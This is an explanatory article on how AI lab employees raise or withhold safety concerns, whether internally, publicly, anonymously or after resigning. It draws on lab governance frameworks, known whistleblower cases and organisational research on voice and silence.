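# Why AI lab employees raise safety concerns after leaving rather than from inside

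## What can an AI lab employee do with a safety concern?

Several of the best-known warnings about advanced AI have come from people who had just resigned from, or lost their jobs at, the companies building it. They publicly described dangers, or failures of care, that few outsiders had heard of. These warnings have created a common impression, possibly wrong, that staff at AI companies wait until they leave to raise safety concerns. Outsiders see a resignation statement, but they rarely see the meetings and memos that came before it, and they do not see the colleagues who had the same worry and stayed. Judging whether the impression is right requires knowing how these companies make decisions about safety and what an employee who disagrees with one can do.

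A frontier AI lab is a company that develops frontier models, which are the most capable foundation models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) describes foundation models as general-purpose systems that take large amounts of data and computing power to build and can support many different applications. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) counts Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta as the five companies at the frontier. Although people still call them labs, all five are businesses or parts of businesses, with products to ship.

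### Who sees a problem and who decides

The people who work on a new model before release are usually the first to notice its dangers. Researchers train it, evaluation teams test whether it can help a novice make a biological weapon, and red-teamers try to break its safeguards. Much of what they learn stays in the company. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies, argues that many risks will be visible only to insiders. Its July 2026 guide to whistleblower protections also describes a stark gap in information between the industry and its regulators. AIWI campaigns on this issue, but the companies' own documents also suggest that insiders know more than the public. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company shares its full Risk Reports, which regularly assess the dangers of its models, with at least 200 employees. The public version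 may omit passages to protect trade secrets or to keep hazardous details from spreading.

The people who find a danger do not usually decide what to do about it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 2025, sets out the company's procedure. Staff write one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, which can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose others. But the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them.

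*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version of the framework was under way, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still used the existing framework's thresholds to class its Astra model as "Critical" for cybersecurity. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team and says that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) points out that neither side disputes that the work is divided by subject. An employee whose concern spans two subjects may therefore find that nobody below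 the head of safety is responsible for all of it.

At Anthropic, experts draft a Risk Report and collect criticism from colleagues. Two people, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead. The Responsible Scaling Officer is the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. The two inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, after they decide. The board and the Trust must explicitly approve the decision only when the case for proceeding relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's model adds little to the dangers other developers already create.

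Stelling and colleagues compared the safety frameworks of twelve companies and found that most left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Google DeepMind's framework referred only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". The comparison covers only published documents, so a company's actual procedures may be firmer or weaker than its framework suggests.

### Six courses of action

In research on organisations, *voice* means raising a problem, concern or suggestion at work with someone who could act on it. An engineer's remark to a manager and a letter to the board are both voice. *Silence* means knowingly withholding a concern one could have raised, so the term doesn't cover an employee who never noticed the problem. *Exit*, which the economist Albert Hirschman contrasted with voice in 1970, means leaving, with or without saying why. For an AI lab employee, these amount to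 six courses of action.

The most common option is to raise the concern inside the company. Any OpenAI employee can use the company's Raising Concerns Policy to report a suspected violation of its *Preparedness Framework* or a worry about how the company is applying it. Anthropic accepts named and anonymous reports. But employees raise many concerns only informally, through a comment on a draft or an awkward question at a staff meeting.

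An employee can also speak publicly while keeping the job. TIME reported that in June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind issued an open letter asking for a "right to warn" regulators, board members and the public about AI risks. Another current employee, OpenAI research scientist Joshua Achiam, criticized the letter publicly on X, writing that safety work depends on colleagues keeping confidences and that the letter was "a massive crack in that foundation".

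An employee can *leak*, which means giving internal information to outsiders, usually a journalist, without authorisation and without being publicly named. AIWI has documented 16 anonymous cases at AI companies and 6 in which the insider came forward by name, and it reports that anonymous accounts given through journalists now far outpace named disclosures. These counts include only cases that became public, so they do not show how many people raised similar concerns with a manager and went no further.

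An employee who keeps a safety concern private leaves outsiders no sign of it. Even quitting over the concern reveals little if the employee doesn't give a reason, because the departure looks the same as leaving for a better offer. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and left the company the following spring. When TIME wrote about his departure in June 2024, he had given no public reason for it.

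The remaining option is to leave and speak publicly. Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, quit OpenAI in May 2024 and said that safety culture there had taken a "backseat" to new products. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance there, had resigned a month earlier. He wrote online that he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly if it built artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most economically valuable work).

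People combine these options. Someone may argue inside the company for a year, resign, and then call a reporter. The signatories of the 2024 letter had this sequence in mind when they asked companies not to retaliate against anyone who went public after trying internal channels without success. So a statement made after a resignation is not, by itself, evidence that the person was silent before resigning.

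*Whistleblowing* can involve more than one of the six options. It means that a current or former member of an organisation tells someone able to act about suspected wrongdoing or danger. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, a policy paper, sorts disclosures by who receives them: the employer, a government body, or anyone else, often the press. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the Institute for Law & AI, adds that a whistleblower may report something dangerous that broke no law. Both an internal report and a leak can therefore be whistleblowing. A report to a regulator goes outside the company without becoming public, and a person can make one before or after leaving.

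### What the terms of employment add

Most employees in the United States, including those in California, work *at will*, which means either side can end the job at any time without notice or a stated reason. Some reasons for firing someone are illegal, including retaliation for a legally protected report, but an employee who suspects an illegal reason usually has to contest the dismissal afterward.

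Employees of AI companies promise not to disclose internal information, and this duty commonly continues after they leave, so a researcher who resigns is still not free to describe an unpublished test result. Companies use confidentiality agreements to protect trade secrets, and AI companies also hold details that could help an attacker. The dispute is over how much the agreements should cover. The signatories of the 2024 letter, in the text carried by VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, complained that broad agreements "block us from voicing our concerns, except to the very companies" that might be failing to deal with them. A *non-disparagement agreement*, which is a promise not to criticise the company, goes further in one respect, because it may cover facts that are true and already public.

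An employee who raises a concern may also have money at stake. AI labs pay staff partly in equity (shares or share-like units), which employees earn in stages. If a grant of 4,000 units is spread evenly over four years, someone who leaves after two years keeps 2,000, the *vested* equity, and gives up the rest. Even vested equity may be hard to sell, because shares in a private company do not trade on a stock exchange and the holder may need the company's consent. William Saunders, a safety researcher who resigned from OpenAI in February 2024, told TIME that he might lose access to vested equity worth millions of dollars by giving an interview. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign the non-disparagement agreement that OpenAI then asked of departing staff. OpenAI later said it would not take back equity from people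 who criticised it.

### Three kinds of concern

Suppose an evaluator learns that managers told a regulator they had run a safety test when nobody had. Existing protections suit this kind of suspected breach of law fairly well, because there is a rule, an event and probably a paper trail. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025) highlight a section of California's Labor Code that forbids retaliation against employees who report violations of law to a government agency or inside the company.

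Suppose an engineer at Anthropic finds that a monitoring system listed in the latest Risk Report has stopped running and that nobody plans to disclose it. This would breach the company's published safety commitments. Anthropic has promised to keep its practice in line with its Risk Reports or else to track and report noteworthy departures from them, so the engineer can compare the promise with what happened. The breach may also have legal consequences. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, provides for fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues observe that nobody has settled what counts as a violation. They also found loose wording that makes violations harder to identify, with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to steps as serious as pausing development. An OpenAI employee might think executives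 broke the company's framework by releasing a model without waiting for the Safety Advisory Group, but might well be mistaken, because the framework lets executives decide without the group.

An employee can disagree with the company's whole direction without believing that anyone has broken a rule. Saunders told TIME that he joined OpenAI in 2021 hoping to find it grappling with what would happen to democracy and ordinary people's power once machines could do their work. He came to think that the company was putting those questions off in favour of the next product. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its Safety and Security Committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

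Reporting systems suit incidents. Somebody files a report, an investigator establishes what happened and compares it with a rule, and the company corrects the fault if the report holds up. Anthropic and OpenAI both promise roughly this process for violations of their frameworks. A report that the company is developing AI too fast has no date, culprit or document for an investigator to check. The employee and the chief executive may agree on every fact but disagree about how likely a disaster is, or about what competitors would do if the company slowed down. An investigator cannot settle that disagreement, and usually answers to the people who decided how fast to go.

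Wider legal definitions would help only partly. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects government employees who reasonably believe they are disclosing a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". LawAI suggested the Act as one possible model in its comments on a draft of the California report. A similar test could cover a hazard in a particular AI model that no regulation yet addresses. It is a poor fit for an objection to the pace of the whole industry, because that danger may be substantial but not specific.

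There is a fair case for keeping disagreements about strategy out of the reporting system, because no company could investigate every objection to its plans, and an employee who argues against a plan and loses has at least been heard. But the employee then has to raise the objection elsewhere and find someone senior who will take it up. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets Californian and European rules, says that the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of certain departments and the executive leadership may propose changes to it. A researcher outside those groups has to persuade someone in them to propose a change.

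A company can also move a concern from one category to another by rewriting its commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026, arguing at length that if one developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead. An employee who thought the company was pressing ahead without adequate safeguards could have accused it of breaking its word before the change, but in most circumstances the same concern would now be a disagreement about strategy.

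## Do AI lab staff really wait until they have left?

Most of the AI lab staff publicly known for raising safety concerns had already told a colleague or manager, so the common impression that staff keep such concerns to themselves at work is mostly wrong about them. The impression that staff go public only after leaving has more support. People who criticise a lab alone and under their own names have often left it, while current staff more often talk to journalists anonymously or sign a statement with many colleagues.

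### The named cases

AIWI searched for every known whistleblowing case at leading AI and technology companies and found more than 70. It kept those that concerned AI safety or the frontier AI companies, and had published 22 of them by March 2026. The six named cases range well beyond AI labs and include a Tesla employee's reports about car safety and a Google researcher's objection to a censored search engine for China. Only one comes from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it covers Daniel Kokotajlo and the other signatories of the 2024 "right to warn" letter.

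When AIWI announced the collection, it wrote that insiders in all six named cases had tried internal channels first, but its own overview lists only four cases as moving from internal to external channels. It lists the other two as external only. These are Kokotajlo's case and that of Frances Haugen, who took tens of thousands of pages of internal documents from Facebook to the press and the US authorities in 2021.

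Kokotajlo and Haugen both say they spoke up at work, however. In a New York Times article that the NZ Herald republished, Kokotajlo said he had told Sam Altman in 2023 that OpenAI should "pivot to safety". By his account, Altman claimed to agree, but little changed. Haugen told the British parliament's Joint Committee on the draft Online Safety Bill that she had "flagged repeatedly" that critical teams were understaffed, and was told that Facebook achieved unimaginable things with few resources (*Consideration of government’s draft Online Safety Bill*, 2021). These complaints count as voice, so all six spoke inside first. AIWI's "external only" label makes sense only if it refers to formal reports, or to the particular matters that Haugen and Kokotajlo later made public.

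AIWI built the case studies from public sources and invited the whistleblowers to review them, but it did not ask the companies to comment. An employer might well dispute whether an employee gave a warning, or how clearly. Facebook did respond to Haugen in public, but its response does not establish what she told her managers. According to AIWI's *Frances Haugen*, company spokespeople said that she had worked there for less than two years, had not attended high-level meetings and was testifying about matters she had not directly worked on.

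At least three of the six people at the centre of these cases resigned before going public. Shane Jones took his concerns about Microsoft's image generator to the Federal Trade Commission and the US Senate without resigning first, and AIWI lists him as still working at Microsoft. Six cases chosen by a campaigning organisation cannot show which course is more common.

### Current staff who speak out

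Leaking lets employees warn the public and keep their jobs, as long as their employer doesn't identify them. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* followed 30 anonymous cases between March 2025 and February 2026 and judged that 16 concerned AI safety. Most reached the public through the press. In one, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that the company had cut safety evaluations from months to days. In another, an anonymous Meta employee was the source for a Reuters story about an internal document that allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document existed and revised it.

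Leakers cannot count on staying anonymous. In one of the 16 cases, itself a leak, The Information reported that OpenAI's security team had given a custom version of ChatGPT access to internal messages, email and documents so that it could compare them with news stories and identify who had seen the leaked information.

These 16 cases are weaker evidence about lab employees than they first appear, because some of the sources were government officials and others had already left the company they described. In one case, Joshua Achiam publicly objected, while still at OpenAI, to the subpoenas it had sent to nonprofit critics. The collection shows that some current staff go to the press without waiting to leave, but it rarely shows whether they tried a manager first. AIWI's summaries mention earlier internal warnings in only a few cases, such as that of xAI, where former employees said safety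 teams had "repeatedly warned management".

Anonymity can hide how many current employees raise concerns, as it did with the 2024 letter. Seven of the 13 signatories gave their names, and all but one of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, had left their companies. AIWI reports that four of the six anonymous signatories still worked at OpenAI, so only one of the five current employees who signed was named. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that the current OpenAI staff withheld their names because they feared retaliation.

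By 2026 many more current employees were signing public statements. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, hundreds of staff at Google and OpenAI urged their employers to keep refusing military use of their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. In July a far larger group signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

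"Pacing the Frontier" is an imperfect counterexample, though, because signing it did not mean defying an employer. The statement did not ask any company to slow down. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even so, 267 of the statement's 1,134 signatories were anonymous when the GitHub user akrolsmir copied the list on 28 July (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

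In September 2026, two Anthropic employees publicly backed parts of a departing colleague's warning while still working there. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means making AI that is far more capable than people act as intended. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports both statements. Hubinger and Marks are both senior, and they were criticising the state of the field as much as their employer. A junior evaluator with a complaint about one release may feel less free to post it.

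### What whistleblowers do in other industries

There are too few AI cases to establish a usual order of events, so it helps to look at other industries. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 whistleblowers from 15 industries, in cases from 1978 to 2020. Half of the whistleblowers' first reports went to someone inside the organisation and half to someone outside. At least 83% of their last reports went outside.

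In their data, at least 77% of the insiders made a report while still employed, and at least 67% of all the whistleblowers first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. These figures suggest that people who eventually become known as whistleblowers seldom wait until they leave to report concerns. But a report may be internal, so the figures do not mean that three-quarters went public before leaving.

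Beri and Baker drew their cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers. As they acknowledge, their sample contains only famous cases in which the whistleblower succeeded in getting a report through. It leaves out people who told nobody, and it probably understates how often people raise concerns internally first, since internal reports that work rarely become famous.

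The same selection affects their other results. Of the 30 whistleblowers, 17 (57%) certainly suffered retaliation, and the figure rises to 20 (67%) if every unclear case is counted. The rate among everyone who raises a concern could be much lower, because a dismissal often turns a workplace dispute into news. Only 13% sought anonymity, which Beri and Baker attribute largely to the fame of their cases. In AIWI's collection, almost three-quarters of the cases are anonymous, because AIWI searched for anonymous press stories. Neither percentage measures how often whistleblowers in general hide their names.

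*Whistleblowing as a protracted process* (Vandekerckhove and Phillips, 2019) is a larger study that uses notes from a British advice line for people worried about wrongdoing at work, rather than famous cases. Vandekerckhove and Phillips started with 1,000 callers from 2009 and 2010 and excluded 132 who had not yet raised their concern with anyone. For the remaining 868, they recorded whom the caller had approached at each attempt, up to the fourth.

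| Attempt | People who made it | Inside the organisation | Outside | Trade union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 868 | 89.6% | 8.6% | 1.7% |
| Second | 484 | 72.3% | 23.8% | 3.9% |
| Third | 142 | 59.9% | 35.9% | 4.2% |
| Fourth | 22 | 45.5% | 50.0% | 4.5% |

About half the callers went first to their line manager and another 22% to higher management. Fewer than 1% began with the media. As attempts failed, callers turned to someone more independent, though most were still trying inside their organisation at the third attempt. Vandekerckhove and Phillips conclude that whistleblowing is usually a drawn-out process rather than a single decision to speak or stay silent. They cite Rothschild and Miethe's interviews with more than 200 American whistleblowers, many of whom became whistleblowers almost by accident. These people had told a manager about a problem, expecting the manager to fix it,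 and considered going outside only after two internal attempts.

People whose managers solve the problem have little reason to call the advice line, so counting them would push the share who start inside even higher. But people who went straight to a reporter might never have called either, and counting them would lower it. The callers' jobs were also very different from an AI researcher's, with 29% in health or social care and about 1% in science and technology. Surveys of Australian public servants, which did not depend on anyone seeking advice, found a similar pattern. Vandekerckhove and Phillips report that 97% of the whistleblowing in those surveys began inside the organisation and 90% never left it.

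### Why leavers are easier to see

If most employees raise their concerns internally first, and most of those concerns never leave the company, the ones the public hears about will be unrepresentative. Suppose 100 employees of an AI lab have a safety concern, and 70 of them raise it internally. Of those 70, 60 stay at the company and ten leave and speak publicly. Of the 30 who don't raise it internally, 25 stay silent, four leave quietly, and one goes public while still employed.

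Of the 11 people who have spoken publicly, ten have left their labs. All ten had raised concerns inside first, so they did not wait until they left to speak up. The other person went public without raising concerns inside first and still works at their lab.

The public would see the same thing at a company where far fewer employees raised concerns internally. Suppose that only ten of the 100 concerned employees speak up inside, and all ten then leave and speak publicly. Another 85 stay silent, four leave quietly, and one goes public while employed. The public still hears from 11 people, ten of whom spoke up inside before leaving, but the share of concerned employees who spoke up at work is 10% instead of 70%. Better research on the 11 would not reveal this difference, because it lies entirely among the people who never spoke publicly.

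### Never raised, ignored or overruled

Even a well-documented resignation can leave it unclear what happened inside the company. The employee may never have raised the concern, or may have raised it and received no real answer. Or someone with authority may have considered it properly and decided against them. In each case, the employee might say that the company neglects safety, and the company might reply that it takes safety seriously.

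While working on counterespionage at Facebook, Haugen saw things that worried her about national security, but she never raised them. She told the committee that she had "no idea how to escalate them", because she no longer trusted the managers above her. She did raise staffing shortages, and by her account she got a slogan in reply. A safe way to bypass her managers might have helped with the national security concerns, but it would have done little about the staffing shortages unless whoever received her report had to give a proper answer.

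Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI looks more like a case of being overruled. Leike wrote that he had been disagreeing with the company's leaders about its priorities "for quite some time" (Fortune, 2025), so they evidently knew his view. Another reporting channel would only have repeated the disagreement to them. Changing the outcome would have required different leaders or someone able to overrule them. Being overruled does not prove that an employee was right, because leaders have to choose between competing warnings and some of the warnings they reject will be mistaken.

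Kokotajlo's conversation with Altman is harder to classify. Altman may have agreed with the warning and then ignored it, or he may have weighed it against OpenAI's other aims and kept to the existing plan, overruling Kokotajlo without telling him. An employee in that position may not know which happened, which is one reason to want a written explanation.

The British data do not separate the two either. After a first attempt, only 16% of the callers whose notes covered the outcome thought the wrongdoing had stopped or a serious investigation was under way. The most common result was "nothing is done", but Vandekerckhove and Phillips used that category both for managers who ignored a concern and for managers who denied there was any wrongdoing. They also had only the callers' accounts.

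### What nobody has counted

There is fairly good evidence that people who go public about a danger at work have usually told someone inside first, and no sign that AI lab staff are an exception. Some of them object to being required to do so. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) accepts that staff should start with an anonymous process that reaches the board, regulators and an independent expert body, but only once an adequate one exists. Until then, it says, employees should remain free to go to the public.

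Calculating how often AI lab staff speak up inside would require a count of the concerns they raise internally, including informal ones, and an estimate of how many people had a concern and told nobody. A company could supply part of the count from its records, but only a confidential survey could reach the people who told nobody. In August 2024 Senator Chuck Grassley asked OpenAI for a much narrower figure, the number of requests employees had made to disclose information to federal authorities. Even a complete answer would leave out concerns that employees took to a line manager, the person about half of the British callers went to first.

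## Why do employees keep concerns to themselves: fear or futility?

Employees who have a concern and tell nobody rarely appear in studies of whistleblowers. Other researchers have looked for them by asking ordinary staff in banks, hospitals and technology companies what they kept to themselves and why. The answers mostly describe either fear, the expectation that speaking up will harm the speaker, or futility, the expectation that it will change nothing. The two call for different remedies, because protection from punishment does little for an employee who expects a polite hearing and then no change.

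### The reasons people give

In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees recruited from part-time MBA classes. Of these, 34 had at least once felt unable to tell a boss about an issue they thought important. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up at work, which means many people who felt comfortable had still held back on particular issues.

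The employees most often kept quiet about the competence of a colleague or boss (37.5%) and faults in how the organisation worked (35%). Fewer said they kept quiet about disagreements with company policies or decisions (22.5%) or about ethics and fairness (20%). Most gave more than one reason for staying silent.

| What the employee expected from speaking up | Share | People out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
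| A reputation as a troublemaker, complainer or tattletale | 30% | 12 |
| Damage to a working relationship | 27.5% | 11 |
| No change | 25% | 10 |
| Punishment, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% | 9 |
| Trouble or embarrassment for someone else | 20% | 8 |

The ranking of the first four reasons means little, because only three more people gave the most common one than gave the least common. The range of fears is more informative. Employees worried about their standing with colleagues at least as often as about their jobs, and a law against unfair dismissal would not protect that standing.

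Milliken and colleagues suggest how being seen as a troublemaker could do an employee lasting harm. Coworkers may take the person's ordinary questions in meetings as attacks. They trust the person less, leave them out of discussions and become slower to help, until the person's work suffers. The researchers call this account speculative, but some interviewees described something similar. A woman in financial services said that after getting such a label, "it's very, very difficult to get any work done".

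Of the 34 people who had held back, 26 believed that colleagues knew about the same problem and felt just as unable to raise it. A manager who hears no concerns therefore can't conclude that nobody has noticed a problem. Some people had learned to keep quiet from a bad reaction to something they said, and others from seeing what happened to a colleague.

The interviewees were fairly young and described events from memory. MBA students probably like to think of themselves as people who speak up, so Milliken and colleagues expected any bias in the answers to understate how much the students stayed silent.

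### Rules that nobody states

An employee may keep quiet without feeling afraid. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, studied beliefs about speaking up that people take for granted. According to Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, they found that reluctance to speak could feel like "a sense of inappropriateness" instead of intense fear. Someone who thinks it would be rude to question a plan in front of the boss's boss may stay silent without weighing the risks.

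Detert and Edmondson began with interviews at a large corporation, where employees held back even suggestions meant to help the company. They then used a survey to check whether the same beliefs were common elsewhere. In two further studies they turned five of the beliefs into questionnaire measures and found that these helped to predict silence beyond what other factors already explained. A blog post on the research, *Implicit voice theories* (2012), lists the five:

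- The person who created a process will take criticism of it personally.
- Nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- Nobody should go over the boss's head.
- Nobody should embarrass the boss in public.
- Speaking up damages careers.

Only the last of these is plainly about punishment. A careful scientist who doesn't fear the boss could still stay silent because of the rule about solid data.

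*Managing Insidious Barriers to Upward Communication in Organizations* later tested the five rules. The rule against embarrassing the boss in public predicted supervisors' reports of how often employees spoke up, while only the other four predicted employees' own reports. Supervisors and employees may notice different kinds of speaking up. People who report both their beliefs and their behaviour in one questionnaire may also make the two match. Much of the research on silence relies on self-report alone, so its findings deserve some caution.

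### Bosses who cannot act and leaders who will not

Employees also consider whether the person listening could act on their concern. *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* (Detert and Treviño, 2010) reports on 89 interviews at a high-tech multinational, in two manufacturing and two research and development units chosen for their very different scores on the speak-up questions in a company survey. When employees explained why speaking up seemed risky or pointless, they mentioned leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as their immediate bosses.

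Their reasons depended on which leader they had in mind. According to *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, a summary of the study on the website Psych Safety, employees talking about their immediate bosses mentioned futility about 1.8 times as often as fear. They thought the boss lacked the power to fix the problem. With more senior leaders, fear was more common, and employees who did mention futility thought the leader was not interested. Much of the fear of senior leaders was a habit of deferring to rank and had little to do with how a particular leader behaved. So an employee might tell a sympathetic manager about a problem, learn that the manager can't solve it, and be too wary to take it to someone who can.

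Managers may feel the same futility. UNC Executive Development's *Employees Have a Voice* describes research suggesting that managers often avoid asking for ideas because they lack the authority to act on them, and asking would create an expectation that they would act. Where managers lack that authority, employees may be right to think that telling them is pointless.

Having little power may itself make people quieter. Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan ran a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers and one of employees across many industries. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up* reports that feeling powerless played a key part in silence. The effect was much smaller when employees thought their supervisor was open to input, according to IEDP's *Why Don’t Employees Speak-Up?*. The experiment adds some support that surveys alone can't provide,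 although a laboratory can't reproduce years of working for the same person.

Milliken and colleagues suggested that companies could let employees bypass the hierarchy through a formal channel, such as an ombudsman who receives concerns in confidence. Some employees in Detert and Treviño's study were suspicious of that idea. One asked, "Who pays the ombudsman's salary?" Detert and Treviño argued that hotlines and open-door policies can make employees feel less safe, because a company that needs special channels for speaking up seems to be admitting that speaking up is dangerous. The interviews show that some employees reason this way, but they don't show that a company would hear more concerns if it closed its hotline.

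### Speaking more is not the same as withholding less

*Psychological safety* is a team's shared belief that members can speak up or admit error without being punished or humiliated. According to The New York Times' *Why Is It So Hard to Speak Up at Work?*, the psychologist William Kahn first wrote about the idea in 1990, and Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School popularised it. Edmondson's 1999 article on work teams treated it as something a team shares, not as a trait of confident people. The same engineer might therefore speak freely in one team and hold back in another. In *Psychological Safety*, Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues combined 136 samples from research on the idea, covering more than 22,000 people.

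Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021), in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, found only partial support for an assumption often made in advice to companies, that people will speak up if their team feels safe. They first pooled the results of many earlier studies in a meta-analysis. The correlation between how much employees spoke up and how much they withheld was only −0.15. If voice and silence were simple opposites, it would be close to −1. At −0.15, differences between people in one account for only about 2% of the differences in the other.

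The studies add up a person's behaviour over many issues, so one employee can both speak up more and withhold more than another, even though no single concern can be both raised and withheld. Suppose one evaluator at an AI lab notices 20 problems in a month, raises 14 and keeps six private, while a colleague on a quieter project notices four, raises three and keeps one private. The first evaluator has the higher total for both behaviours.

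Sherf and colleagues found that voice was more closely related to *perceived impact*, the belief that speaking up will make a difference, while silence was more closely related to psychological safety. Psych Safety's *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* reports the figures from the 162 papers in their analysis. Perceived impact accounted for 67% of the explained variation in voice, and psychological safety for 28%. For silence, psychological safety accounted for 85% and perceived impact for 11%. These percentages cover only the variation the analysis could explain, so they do not mean that 85% of silence comes from feeling unsafe. There was also less evidence on silence, with about 12,500 respondents compared with more than 50,000 for voice.

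Sherf and colleagues draw on a psychological theory that people have one system for pursuing rewards and another for avoiding threats. People speak up mainly to change something, so they do it more when they think change is possible. Feeling threatened makes them withhold concerns more, because withholding is mainly a way to avoid harm. The researchers then followed employees for six months and found the same pattern. According to Psych Safety, employees' beliefs about impact and safety predicted how much they later spoke up and how much they withheld, but neither behavior predicted their later beliefs. This makes it less likely that people merely adjust their beliefs to fit what they have already done, though an experiment would be stronger evidence.

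Milliken's interviewees, however, often gave futility as a reason for silence, and in Detert and Treviño's study it was the main complaint about immediate bosses. This may be because these researchers asked about occasions when somebody had held back, and on any single occasion a person either speaks or doesn't. An employee who has given up on the company may stop thinking of concerns as things to raise. On a questionnaire, that employee would score low on voice but not necessarily high on silence, because silence means knowingly withholding something. If so, futility is easy to miss, and a company that asked its staff only whether they felt safe would not find it.

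The distinction has become central to the field. Psych Safety singles out the work of Sherf and colleagues as the most consequential finding in Morrison's 2023 review of research on voice and silence. The review also separates suggestions for improvement from warnings about problems. Most safety concerns at an AI lab are warnings, and giving a warning makes people more anxious, while making a suggestion tends to make them proud.

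*Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice* (Lainidi, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), a more recent meta-analysis of 84 studies with 34,975 participants, supports the separation but also shows how weak the evidence is. People with more burnout reported more silence (a correlation of 0.43) and somewhat less voice (−0.28). In the studies that measured silence out of fear and silence out of futility separately, the two had almost the same correlation with emotional exhaustion (0.38 and 0.39). Giving up on speaking may be as exhausting as being afraid to speak, or exhausted people may be more prone to both kinds of silence.

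None of the 84 studies could show which came first, because all were correlational and 58 measured everything at one point in time. Lainidi and colleagues rated the quality of 65 as fair, 19 as poor and none as good. Among the 33 studies of silence and emotional exhaustion, the poor ones found a much stronger link than the fair ones. Only four of those 33 came from Western countries, and the link in those four was weaker.

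### How researchers measure silence

Hospitals are a closer comparison with AI safety than most offices are, because someone can die if nobody raises a concern. *Speaking up about patient safety in psychiatric hospitals* (Schwappach and Niederhauser, 2019) surveyed staff at six Swiss hospitals about how often in the previous four weeks they had had a specific concern about patient safety, raised one, or chosen not to. Most people can remember the past four weeks, and the questions were about what staff did rather than their attitudes.

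Of the 817 people who answered, 65% had a concern at least once, 72% raised one and 25% kept one to themselves. About 13% stayed silent when they had information that might have prevented a safety incident. The 25% is a share of all respondents, including people with nothing to report. If everyone who withheld a concern was among the 529 people who reported having one, about 39% of that group withheld one.

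The answers are somewhat inconsistent. 572 people said they had raised a concern, but only 529 said they had had one, so more than 40 must have understood the questions differently or answered carelessly. A bigger problem is that only 23% of the staff who received the survey completed it. People who keep concerns to themselves at work may also be less willing to answer questions about it, in which case the true rate of silence would be higher than the survey found.

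Nurses reported having more concerns than doctors or psychologists, and they reported more speaking up and more withholding. This fits the finding that voice and silence are not opposites. Nurses may have seen more problems and so had more chances to do both. They were also more likely to agree that they sometimes became discouraged because nothing changed after they expressed a concern, averaging 3.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.1 for doctors and 1.8 for psychologists.

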